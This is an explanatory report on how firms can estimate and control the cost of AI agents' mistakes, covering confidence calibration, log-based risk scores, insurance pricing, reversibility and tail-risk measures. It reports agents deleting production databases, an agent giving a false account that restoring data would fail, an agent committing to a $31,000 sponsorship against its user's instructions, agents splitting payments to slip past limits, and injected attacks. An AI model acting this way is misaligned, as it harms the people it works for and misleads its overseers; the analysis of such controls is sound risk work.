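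Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, how confident they were after each task. Average confidence was closer to the actual success rate in newer models, particularly Anthropic's. Newer models' confidence also distinguished successes from failures better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions. The paper's detailed τ-bench plots are less encouraging than its summary. They show that all the agents were severely overconfident and that, for most models, setting aside low-confidence jobs worked no better than setting aside jobs at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Since τ-bench is the closest of these tests to refund work, a firm should be wary of relying on stated confidence for refunds.

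The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was in its wrong answers. On a set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 0.859 without tools to 0.967 after training with web search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.971 to 0.890 after training with a code interpreter, probably because running code exposes some mistakes. If larger models behave similarly, a firm should trust an agent's confidence less after the agent looks up a supplier online than after it recalculates an invoice total.

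The estimate could also come from the probability the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes the call. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) found that most of these probabilities are close to 1, which makes it hard to tell good calls from bad ones.

### Repeated runs, second checks and logs

A firm can also run the agent several times without letting its actions take effect, and check whether it proposes the same action each time. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2 × success rate − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Scores were low across the models they tested, so an agent that handles a job correctly once may well get it wrong the next time.

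Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the action is right. Five failures in five runs also get a consistency score of 1, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If the packaging invoice is a forgery, five runs that read the same email could all propose paying the thief.

A second model can check the proposal instead, and its estimate depends on its instructions. Kaddour and colleagues asked the reviewing model to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one task, the model gave a one-line change that failed an 85 per cent chance of being correct in an ordinary review. When told to look for bugs first, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and lowered the estimate to 25 per cent. Across all the tasks, the bug-finding instruction reduced the share of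 failures rated at least 70 per cent likely to succeed from 72 to 45 per cent, but raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

Part of that gain came from lowering every estimate. The bug-finding instructions reduced GPT's confidence about equally for good and bad code, so they did not help distinguish the two. For Claude and Gemini, the reduction was larger on bad code, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

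Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. When all three models judged the tasks before any work had begun, they agreed on the outcome 87 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. Mostly, the models agreed that a task would succeed and it then failed.

The agent's log can also help predict whether the agent will succeed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates 48 features from the log, such as how the language model's word-by-word probabilities change between steps, and feeds them into a simple statistical model. On a set of factual questions, the statistical model's AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.655 for the agent's stated confidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was 0.706, compared with 0.593.

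The method needs past logs labelled as successes or failures. The team used samples of 100 to 400 when comparing it with more complex models. Another language model labelled the logs and agreed with human experts 90 to 95 per cent of the time. That level of agreement may be enough when agents fail often, but would not be for payments that go wrong 2 per cent of the time, because labelling mistakes would outnumber real errors.

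Log features may also do little more than identify long tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict its own success in two text games and a simulated web shop. Training raised the AUROC from 0.462 to 0.850 in the shop, and to 0.681 and 0.722 in the games. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.799 in the shop and outperformed the trained model in both games.

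In a further experiment with live agents, Hathidara found that the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An approval gate that used such a signal might flag complicated invoices but still miss the one the agent had misread.

### Correcting the probabilities

A rule based on confidence needs calibrated estimates, meaning probabilities that match observed frequencies. For example, of the decisions given a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 5 per cent should turn out to be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes calibrated estimates as hard to obtain when agents use tools.

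To check this, a firm takes past decisions with known outcomes, groups them by stated probability, and counts the errors in each group. The numbers below are invented.

| Stated probability of error | Decisions | Errors | Observed error rate | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 2% |
| 3% | 300 | 18 | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 16% | 16% |

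The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of decisions. Here it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.2 percentage points, or 0.022.

The last column uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit to the observed rates that never falls as the stated probability rises. The observed rate drops from 6 to 3.5 per cent between the second and third rows, so the method merges them and gives both the combined rate of 5 per cent (25 errors in 500 decisions). If the model had stated 1 per cent for decision B, the correction would raise it to 2 per cent and would raise B's expected loss from $360 to $720. The firm should then test the corrected rates on later decisions that it did not use for the fitting.

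Isotonic regression needs a lot of data. Seven errors in 200 decisions are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.4 to 7 per cent, so the dip in the table may be due to chance. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, which makes it steadier with small samples. Temperature scaling uses only one, a constant that divides the logarithm of the odds. A constant of 1.5 turns a stated 1 per cent into about 4.5 per cent. On GPQA, Zhang and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of the model's word probabilities from 0.424 to 0.139.

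These corrections leave the ranking essentially unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Giving every task the same 35 per cent chance of success would also produce an ECE near zero, but it would not help anyone decide which code to check.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* considers calibration secondary when software only has to choose between making a call and abstaining, because a good ranking is enough for that choice. A dollar estimate needs calibration as well as a good ranking, because doubling the estimated probability of error for payments but not for deletions could change their order in the queue.

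### When a good estimate goes bad

A correction applies only to the agent that produced the data. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, while Opus 4.7, released five months later, was consistently underconfident. A firm that kept its old correction after that upgrade would have overestimated the chance of error. The researchers add that even minor changes to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour, and they recommend retesting after each update. A firm can still use the old version's record as the broad group in the blending formula, with a small *k*, while it collects results for the new version.

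New kinds of work cause similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues trained a general version of their log-based model on several datasets and tested it on GAIA, which was not one of them. It had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared there, which suggests that some warning signs carry over between tasks. But a record of domestic payments contains no examples of a foreign supplier with an unfamiliar account format, so the firm should treat its first payments to such suppliers as a new group.

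Stored data can also become outdated while the agent stays the same. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72, which doesn't change if the customer moves. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that a stored fact is wrong from its age, its source and whether other records agree with it, with the model's confidence as one more input. They choose between Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a related method by testing each on data not used to fit it. Their tests ran in simulated environments, so a firm would have to learn from its own records how quickly addresses or bank details go out of date.

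An attacker can make even a recent, well-calibrated estimate useless. Past frequencies predict future errors only if new decisions resemble old ones, and a thief can forge an invoice that looks like the ones the firm always pays. If the first forgery succeeds, more will probably follow, and the error rate can rise within days. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their tests, so their calibration results do not cover this case. When an outsider can influence the request, as with bank details that arrive by email, a low estimate is not a good enough reason to skip calling the supplier on a number the firm already had.

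## Estimating what a wrong decision would cost

Calculating an expected loss requires both the probability that a decision is wrong and an estimate of the loss if it is. For a common mistake, such as paying an invoice twice, a firm's accounts may show what past cases cost after the supplier returned the money. Most agent mistakes have no such record, so the firm has to estimate each part of the cost and add up the estimates.

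### The parts of a loss

In this invented example, an online shop's agent proposes a change to the price database. The change should give one group of customers a $20 discount, but as written it gives the discount to everyone. Each hour, 50 orders would come from customers who should pay full price.

| Part of the loss | Assumption | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | The customer pays $20 too little | $20 |
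| Recovery | 30% of customers agree to pay the difference | −$6 |
| Repair work | Staff correct the order and write to the customer | $2 |
| Customer consequences | A few annoyed customers stop buying | $3 |
| Total | | $19 |

The number of orders affected depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. If someone spots it after six hours, it has affected 300 orders and cost $5,700. If it starts on a Friday evening and runs for 48 hours, it affects 2,400 orders and costs $45,600. If staff spot nine in ten such mistakes after six hours and the tenth runs for 48 hours, the loss if wrong averages $9,690. An alert that led someone to stop the discount within an hour would cut the loss to $950 at most.

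A legal dispute may cost $20,000 whether 300 customers complain or 2,400, although more complaints make a dispute more likely. If the chance of a dispute is 1 per cent, it adds $200 to the estimate.

Detection time greatly affected the cost of a software error at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on August 1, 2012. The software was ordinary automation, not an AI agent. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), Knight's order router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

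Before the market opened, another Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. An estimate of time to detection should therefore include all the time until a person steps in, which may be much later than the first warning in a log.

### Reversibility as a probability and a cost

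Calling an action "reversible" leaves out how often the repair works and what it costs when it does. The estimate for decision C, the table deletion, included both, and the general formula is:

loss if wrong = *q* × cost of a successful repair + (1 − *q*) × loss if the repair fails

Here *q* is the chance that the repair succeeds. For a deletion, *q* is the chance that someone notices in time multiplied by the chance that the restore then works.

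The same action can have a different *q* depending on how the agent carries it out. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes an example from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the PocketOS database. Customers who deleted a storage volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's API, where deletions took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

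Suppose, using invented numbers, that permanently losing a volume costs $80,000. With the delay, there is a 95 per cent chance that someone notices the mistake within 48 hours and a 98 per cent chance that the restore then works, so *q* is 93.1 per cent. If a successful restore costs $1,500, the loss if wrong is about $6,900. Without the delay, the firm depends on the provider finding a copy. If that works 60 per cent of the time, and costs $8,000 in disruption when it does, the loss if wrong is $36,800.

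A successful repair can still be expensive. Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back, but the company's founder, Crane, did not know this would happen when he wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup. It lacked some newer customers whom the payment system was still billing, and he expected fixing the mismatch to take weeks.

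The agent's own opinion is a poor basis for estimating *q*. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. The agent's prediction was too pessimistic. An agent that wrongly said a backup would work would do more damage, because a reviewer might rely on that claim and approve the deletion.

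One provider's good result is not enough to estimate *q* either. In the July 2026 Railway forum thread *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026), a customer asked for help after Railway's own agent wiped a database. Railway's automated support account replied that the company could not restore data after actions by a user, including those its agent took on the user's behalf. Delaying the deletion of a storage volume would not necessarily help if an agent erased the data inside it. The only reliable way to estimate *q* is to practise the restore and count how often it works.

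### Turning an agent's log into a dollar estimate

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose trace-economic underwriting, which uses an agent's trace, the log of its tool calls and messages, to estimate losses. They designed it to price insurance, but it can also estimate an action's risk before the action takes effect.

The method assigns a dollar amount to each episode, which is one customer's task together with the log of the agent's work on it. Xu and colleagues chose this unit because the same database command can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank. They exclude general-purpose agents and limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and restricted permissions, so that past episodes are similar enough to learn from.

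Software first sorts each tool call into a class, such as read, write, message, database, financial or delete. It uses fixed text patterns, so an auditor can see why a call was put in its class. This method sometimes misclassifies calls. For example, it can label a coding step as financial because the step contains a financial word.

The software then rates each action on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rating covers |
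|---|---|
| Irreversibility (α) | How hard the action is to undo |
| Blast radius (β) | How many files, records or services it affects |
| Uncertainty (γ) | How unsure the agent is, judged from repeated samples or the class of action |
| Timing (δ) | Where the action comes in the task |
| Attribution (ε) | How clearly the log would show that the agent caused the harm |

The score for an action is:

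*r* = α × (*w*₁σ(β) + *w*₂γ + *w*₃δ + *w*₄ε)

The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The four weights depend on the type of work. For coding they are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25, while for financial work the weight on attribution is 0.50.

Xu and colleagues multiply the other factors by the action's irreversibility, α, so an action that changes nothing scores zero however uncertain the agent is. They set α at 0 for reading a file, 0.10 for editing a file with a saved history, 0.70 for deleting something that can be restored, 0.80 for sending an outside message, 0.90 for making a committed payment and 1.00 for deleting something permanently. A firm can replace these defaults if its backups or approval steps make an action easier to undo.

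The paper gives conflicting rules for the timing rating. Its algorithm divides the step number by the total number of steps, which rates later actions higher, but its labelling guide gives more weight to earlier ones. The total number of steps is also unknown when an approval gate reviews an action.

Next, the method combines the action scores into one score for the episode:

*R* = 0.6 × average score + 0.4 × average of the worst fifth of scores

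The second term stops a long run of harmless reads from hiding one dangerous command. The chance of a claim is then *p* = σ(6*R* − 3). The 6 and −3 are defaults, which a firm should refit to its own labelled logs. Until then, *p* is only a rough score. With the defaults, even an episode with only reads gets a *p* of 4.7 per cent.

The last step converts the chance of a claim into an insured loss:

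*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

*S* is the cost of the damage if there is a claim. *D* is the deductible, the part of each loss the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. The customer also pays a share ρ of the rest. The factor *v*, the average attribution rating, lowers the figure when a claim would be hard to prove from the log.

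*S* comes from a table of assumed losses for each type of work. The average loss is $24,300 for coding, $4,100 for documents, $13,400 for web and support tasks, and $501,000 for finance. Within each type, most of the assumed losses are fairly small and a few are huge. In finance, half are below about $163,000, which is about a third of the average.

### One deletion worked through

Suppose an agent at a software firm has read four files and now proposes to delete a table of customer records, which the firm can restore from a backup. The numbers here are invented, except for the paper's defaults. The deletion has an α of 0.70, a β of 1.0 (so σ(β) ≈ 0.73), an uncertainty of 0.60, a timing of 1.0 and an attribution of 0.90.

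*r* = 0.70 × (0.35 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.546

The four reads score zero and the deletion scores 0.546, so the average over the five actions is 0.109. The worst fifth is the deletion alone. That makes *R* = 0.6 × 0.109 + 0.4 × 0.546 = 0.284, and *p* is about 21.5 per cent.

If the deletion is wrong, it costs $1,000 in 70 per cent of cases, $20,000 in 25 per cent and $60,000 in 5 per cent, or $8,700 on average. For a customer with $35,000 of assets at stake, the paper's defaults give a deductible of $1,750 and a limit of $28,000. The insurer would count nothing for the smallest loss, $18,250 for the middle one and $28,000 for the largest, for an average of about $5,960. With *v* at 0.8 and ρ at 10 per cent, the claimable loss is 0.215 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $5,960, or about $920.

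The total expected loss is 0.215 × $8,700, or about $1,870, and the firm bears roughly half of it even with insurance. A firm without insurance should leave out the deductible, the limit and the two discounts. Otherwise, it would treat a loss as smaller just because nobody could prove who caused it.

With no backup, α would be 1.00 and *p* would rise to about 36 per cent. The method therefore treats a restore path mainly as lowering the chance of a claim, although a backup reduces the cost of deleting the wrong table without making an agent less likely to delete it. A firm that has tested its restores can put the results into *S*, but it shouldn't also lower α for the same backup, because that would count the benefit twice.

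In Xu and colleagues' example, a coding agent repairs a program and then changes a live database without a trial run. The estimated chance of a claim rises from 5.9 to 22.6 per cent at the database change and ends at 22.1 per cent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The worst-fifth term should average the worst two of the agent's ten actions, but the example uses only the worst one. Averaging two gives a chance of about 13 per cent and an expected loss of about $3,800. Xu and colleagues set the limit for stopping an action at 15 per cent, so the database change would go ahead under the corrected figure.

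### How well the estimates performed

Insurers have no published history of closed claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated episodes and on replayed logs.

The simulation had 25,000 episodes, in five runs of 5,000, across four kinds of customer and four kinds of work. A flat price for every customer missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 for prices based on the log and the customer's circumstances. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000.

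The $569 error does not show that the method can predict real losses. For each episode, the simulator drew a hidden chance of failure and generated the action ratings as noisy versions of it. The correct answer was that hidden chance multiplied by an assumed average loss. If real coding mistakes cost ten times the assumed amount, the estimates would be far too low, but the error in this test would still be $569. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar amounts are scenarios and offer the results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as insurance rates.

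The risk score identified failed tasks with an AUROC of 0.637 in 5,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls scored 0.676, while the episode score *R* alone scored only 0.548. Fitting the two constants in the formula for *p* can only preserve or reverse a ranking, so the rise from 0.548 to 0.637 must come from something else in the model.

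A failed coding task may cost nothing, and an agent can do expensive damage while completing a task successfully. In a small trial on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Xu and colleagues found that failed tasks can even look less harmful than successful ones, because an agent that company policy prevents from acting fails the task but leaves a very harmless-looking log.

A human expert reviewed suggested labels for 300 of the real coding logs and left 295 unchanged. The expert saw each suggested label before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. The reasoning behind the loss estimate got a clear "yes" in only 53.7 per cent of cases and "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit does not confirm the size of the losses.

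The final test replayed 1,000 coding logs under different rules for when to intervene. Trace-based control picked an episode for intervention when the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. It picked 18.8 per cent of episodes and reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases to $3,069, 72 per cent lower than with no intervention. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same result but picked 51.3 per cent of episodes. Intervening whenever the agent used a delete, database or financial tool affected 25.7 per cent of episodes and reduced that average to $5,018.

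The comparison favours the trace-based rule, because the same estimated losses were used to choose its episodes and to score its performance, and the AI panel did not have those dollar figures. The savings were also assumed, since nobody stopped a live agent and measured what happened. The result supports the modest claim that a firm whose loss estimates are roughly right can use them to avoid many unnecessary reviews.

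Xu and colleagues also calibrated the prices without one type of customer and tested them on that type. For financial customers, the error was $1,890, compared with $6,080 for a flat price, but only 41 of the 1,000 logs belonged to this group. In another simulation, accurate estimates alone did not keep the insurer solvent. Premiums that included an extra 30 per cent of the average worst-case loss covered claims and costs in only 23.8 per cent of simulated portfolios. Adding the full amount raised this to 79.8 per cent, but fewer customers bought cover.

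### What documented incidents cost

Public incidents can at least show whether the size of an assumed loss is plausible, but few incident reports about AI agents include a usable dollar amount.

| Incident | Published amount | What happened to the money or data |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | No loss published | Lemkin recovered the data |
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | No loss published | Railway recovered the data |
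| Davos sponsorship, January 2026 | About $31,000 promised | The user paid about $4,600 to attend |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | More than $460 million lost | Knight also paid a $12 million penalty |

The Replit agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive offered Lemkin a refund. A refund is based on what the customer paid for the product, so it doesn't show what the deletion cost. Crane's account of PocketOS describes a day of emergency work, the billing mismatch and a call to lawyers, but gives no total cost. Xu and colleagues put the cost of coding-agent deletions in the tens of thousands of dollars, and these two cases can't confirm or refute that estimate.

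The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the Davos case. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up in San Francisco, asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot for him at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland and, against his instructions, agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000, about $4,600, just to attend.

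The agent promised $31,000, but Heyneman paid $4,600, so recording the promised amount as a loss would overstate what he paid nearly sevenfold. Even the $4,600 isn't purely the cost of the mistake, because he got to attend. The agent made the promise in an exchange of messages, so a gate that checked only payment tools would have missed it. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but having it check with the user before sending one.

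Knight's $460 million loss is the best documented of the four and the least like a typical agent's mistake. Xu and colleagues use it only to mark the upper end of financial losses. A firm whose agent pays suppliers one at a time should not include anything like it in an average.

### Why incidents reveal amounts but not frequencies

Calculating how often agents delete the wrong database requires a count of all the deletions they carried out, including the harmless ones. News reports cover only the failures, so two reported failures could come from a thousand deletions or ten million. Xu and colleagues therefore use their 31 public loss events to check the scale of losses, not to estimate how often they occur.

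Reported losses are also unrepresentative, because large losses are more likely to make the news. For example, if 1,000 wrong deletions included 900 that cost $500 each, 90 that cost $5,000 each and ten that cost $100,000 each, the true average would be $1,900. If the press covered only five of the largest cases and one of the middle ones, the reported average would be about $84,000, or about 44 times the true average.

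Early reports can also exaggerate a loss, since the people affected often speak up before they know whether they can recover. Crane published his account while the PocketOS data still seemed lost. Publicity may also improve the outcome. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and got his data back, while the customer in the little-noticed forum thread got a refusal from an automated account. Two cases can't show that publicity helps, but if it does, famous incidents will make recovery look easier than it is for most firms.

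The main gap in the public record is small losses, and a firm can fill it from its own experience. A record of ten corrected refunds and the staff hours they took is more useful for estimating what a mistake in the next refund would cost than any incident in the table.

### Whose loss the figure counts

Car rental firms bore much of the damage at PocketOS because they had to rebuild their bookings. If PocketOS had counted only its own time, legal fees and lost subscriptions, it would have left out most of that work. According to Xu and colleagues, AI providers often disclaim responsibility for such knock-on losses in their contracts, so the people affected may have nobody to claim from.

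A wrong decision can even save the firm money while the customer loses. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a valid $400 refund, and each such refusal costs the firm an average of $30 in complaints. The firm is $370 better off, and the customer is $400 worse off. A gate that counted only the firm's money would rate the refusal as safer than a correct refund.

An exposure figure should have two parts, the firm's own loss and the loss to everyone else. If the firm compensates a customer, that amount moves from the second part to the first, and counting it in both would inflate the total. Investors' losses can also be counted twice. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reported that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Much of that fall presumably reflected the $460 million trading loss, so adding the two would overstate the total.

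The firm's managers should decide how much weight to give other people's losses, though the law sometimes determines it. Whoever sets up the gate should not accidentally make that decision by leaving those losses out of the estimate.

### Harms that need a rule

Some harms to other people, such as a loss of privacy, have no sensible price. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an agent's email reveals a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, and the firm would pay about $50,000 in legal costs if it did. The firm's expected loss is $50, so a gate based only on expected loss might let the email through. But the patient did not agree to that risk and could not undo the disclosure. This is a strong argument for a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to check every outside message that contains medical information.

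The argument for pricing privacy failures is that companies already pay for them. Xu and colleagues' list of loss events includes settlements of $575 million by the credit agency Equifax and $350 million by the phone company T-Mobile. A firm deciding how much to spend on prevention can easily ignore a harm that has no price. A broad rule would also stop a lot of ordinary work. Of the 10,037 public security incidents that Xu and colleagues sorted by type of loss, 93.1 per cent exposed private or secret information. These were security breaches, not agents' everyday actions, but the share suggests how wide the category is.

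Settlements measure what a company paid, which may be far from what the exposed people lost. They are suitable for estimating the firm's own legal costs, but not for deciding whether exposing someone is acceptable. The firm can use a narrow rule for that decision and still record the legal cost for its budget.

There is a similar dispute about safety. Governments put a money value on preventing deaths when they choose between road schemes. Without one, they could spend large sums on a tiny risk while ignoring a larger one. But a government makes that choice in public, for everyone who uses the roads. A firm that priced an agent's command to switch off a safety alarm would set the value itself and would benefit from setting it low. The command should need a person's approval whatever the estimate.

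Financial regulators use rules for much the same reason. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight broke, requires trading firms to have controls that limit the risks of sending orders to the market. A firm that expects its own losses to be small must still have the controls, since a flood of mistaken orders also affects other traders. Rules still need software to enforce them. Knight had set capital limits, but its controls could not stop orders that exceeded them.

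Unfair treatment is harder to catch with either method. One refused refund may look reasonable and cost only $40, even if the agent refuses customers with foreign names twice as often as everyone else. A rule can forbid the agent from using a customer's name or nationality as a reason, but the agent could still treat people differently because of their address or the way they write. To find the pattern, the firm has to compare refusal rates across groups of customers, and a gate that checks refusals one at a time cannot do that.

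## Combining many decisions and allowing for rare large losses

Pricing each decision separately also doesn't show how the losses combine. Expected losses add up even when the errors share a cause, so 1,000 waiting refunds of $400, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, have an expected loss of 1,000 × 0.1 × $400 = $40,000. How far the actual total is likely to be from $40,000 depends heavily on whether the errors are linked.

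### Linked errors

If the errors are independent, chance variations mostly cancel out, and about 100 of the refunds will be wrong. The standard deviation of the total loss is $400 × √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about $3,800, so the firm will almost certainly lose between $30,000 and $50,000.

Now suppose that all 1,000 refunds rely on one price list, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that nothing else can go wrong. The firm has a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of losing $400,000. The average loss is still $40,000, but the standard deviation is $120,000.

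Most real queues fall somewhere in between. If every pair of refunds has the same correlation *r*, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always occur together, then:

standard deviation of the total = *s* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*))

Here *n* is the number of refunds and *s* is the standard deviation for one refund, which is $120. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the result from $3,800 to about $12,600. As the number of refunds grows, the spread per refund shrinks towards zero if the errors are independent, but never falls below $12 if their correlation is 0.01.

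*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this argument to agents from many firms that run on the same underlying model. A fault in the model affects all of them, so adding more agents does not dilute the worst losses. The paper is preliminary theory by two Federal Reserve economists, and its numbers are illustrative. It also concludes that monitoring cannot substitute for preventing irreversible harm, but the proof assumes that review cannot intercept the harmful action, and an approval gate is designed to intercept it. The conclusion is more worrying for a gate whose reviewer is a second copy of the same model, because both copies could miss the same fault.

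Insurers have this problem across their customers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges this risk to be low or manageable for now, because most AI systems still do narrow jobs, but expects that to change quickly. Insurers cope with the linked losses from hurricanes, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a hurricane is easier to reinsure than a fault in a shared model, because it comes from outside and does damage in proportion to its measurable strength.

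A firm can look for shared causes of error in its queue by recording which model version, price list and supplier record each pending decision relies on. If 600 refunds rely on the same line of a price list, someone should check that line before reviewing any of the refunds.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The standard deviation says little about how bad the worst cases are. Two other measures describe them directly. Decision C, the table deletion in the invented queue, has three possible outcomes:

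| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Chance of losing this much or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion was right | 96% | $0 | 96% |
| It was wrong and the backup works | 3.6% | $5,000 | 99.6% |
| It was wrong and the backup fails | 0.4% | $150,000 | 100% |

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss will not exceed with a chosen probability. C's VaR is $0 at 95 per cent and $5,000 at 99 per cent. Neither figure reflects the $150,000 cost of a failed restore, and neither would change if that cost were $15 million.

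Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases. At 99 per cent, these are the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, made up of the 0.4 per cent that cost $150,000 and another 0.6 per cent that cost $5,000:

CVaR = (0.4 × $150,000 + 0.6 × $5,000) ÷ 1 = $63,000

Decision B, the $60,000 payment to changed bank details, has a 2 per cent chance of losing $36,000. Its expected loss is close to C's, but B is riskier by some of the other measures and C by others.

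| Measure | B: payment | C: deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $720 | $780 |
| VaR at 99% | $36,000 | $5,000 |
| CVaR at 99% | $36,000 | $63,000 |

The $36,000 is itself an average. If the firm gets everything back in four thefts out of ten and nothing in the other six, B has a 1.2 per cent chance of losing the whole $60,000. Its expected loss is still $720, but its CVaR rises to $60,000, almost the same as C's. A firm using CVaR therefore has to estimate the range of losses as well as the average.

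Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a variant of CVaR that gives the very worst outcomes extra weight. Before each step, their software samples several possible results, scores the harm in each and checks whether the weighted average fits within what remains of one budget for the whole job. On a Llama model, this cut the success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent reads to about 14 per cent, from 45.5 per cent. The comparison is with an undefended agent, so it does not isolate the benefit of weighting the worst cases. The harm scores are also not in dollars. Sampling works only if it finds the bad outcome, and ten samples would miss a one-in-250 outcome like C's failed restore 96 per cent of the time.

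### How much weight a rare loss deserves

C's 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150,000 adds $600 to its expected loss. That is too little for a firm with $100,000 in the bank, because losing $150,000 could make it miss payroll and close. If closing destroyed a business worth $2 million, the same 0.4 per cent chance would add $8,000. In this case, giving the large loss extra weight makes up for the cost of closing, which the original estimate left out.

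The $600 estimate also depends on the guess that one restore in ten fails. If that guess comes from ten trials with one failure, the true rate could be as high as 40 per cent, which would raise the estimate to $2,400.

A large firm should often go by the average loss anyway. A firm that earns $50 million and makes 1,000 deletions like C each year can expect to lose about $780,000 a year on them. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about $300,000, so even a bad year is affordable. If a safer procedure removed the risk but cost $1,500 per deletion, the firm would spend $1.5 million to save $780,000. A manager who looked only at the $63,000 CVaR of each deletion might buy it.

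This reasoning fails if the deletions share a backup system that works for all of them or for none. About 40 of the 1,000 deletions will be wrong, so if there is a one-in-ten chance that the system has failed, the firm has a one-in-ten chance of losing about $6 million. The average total loss is still $780,000, so the firm can price a single deletion at its average loss, but it should treat the backup system as one large exposure and test it.

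### Splitting one payment into several

A limit on each payment does not limit the total an agent can pay. If refunds up to $500 need no review, an agent can pay a $2,000 refund without review as five refunds of $400. This can happen without any intent to evade the limit, since the shop's software may handle an order item by item, or the agent may try smaller amounts after a refusal.

The remedy is to apply the limit to a running total. A total for each customer catches five refunds to one buyer, but it misses five refunds to invented customers who share a bank account. A total for each receiving account would catch those. An agent could also divide a $50,000 purchase among several suppliers, which would show up only in a total for each purpose, such as a project. Broad totals can raise false alarms, since a wholesaler that honestly returns 40 faulty lamps in a week will look like someone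 splitting a refund.

Chen ran a software test that split a $500 refund into ten $50 coupons. Chen's system subtracts a reserve for each action, a deliberately high estimate of its loss, from a fixed budget. The single refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500. Each coupon fell within the cap for small payments and needed no reserve, so all $500 went out.

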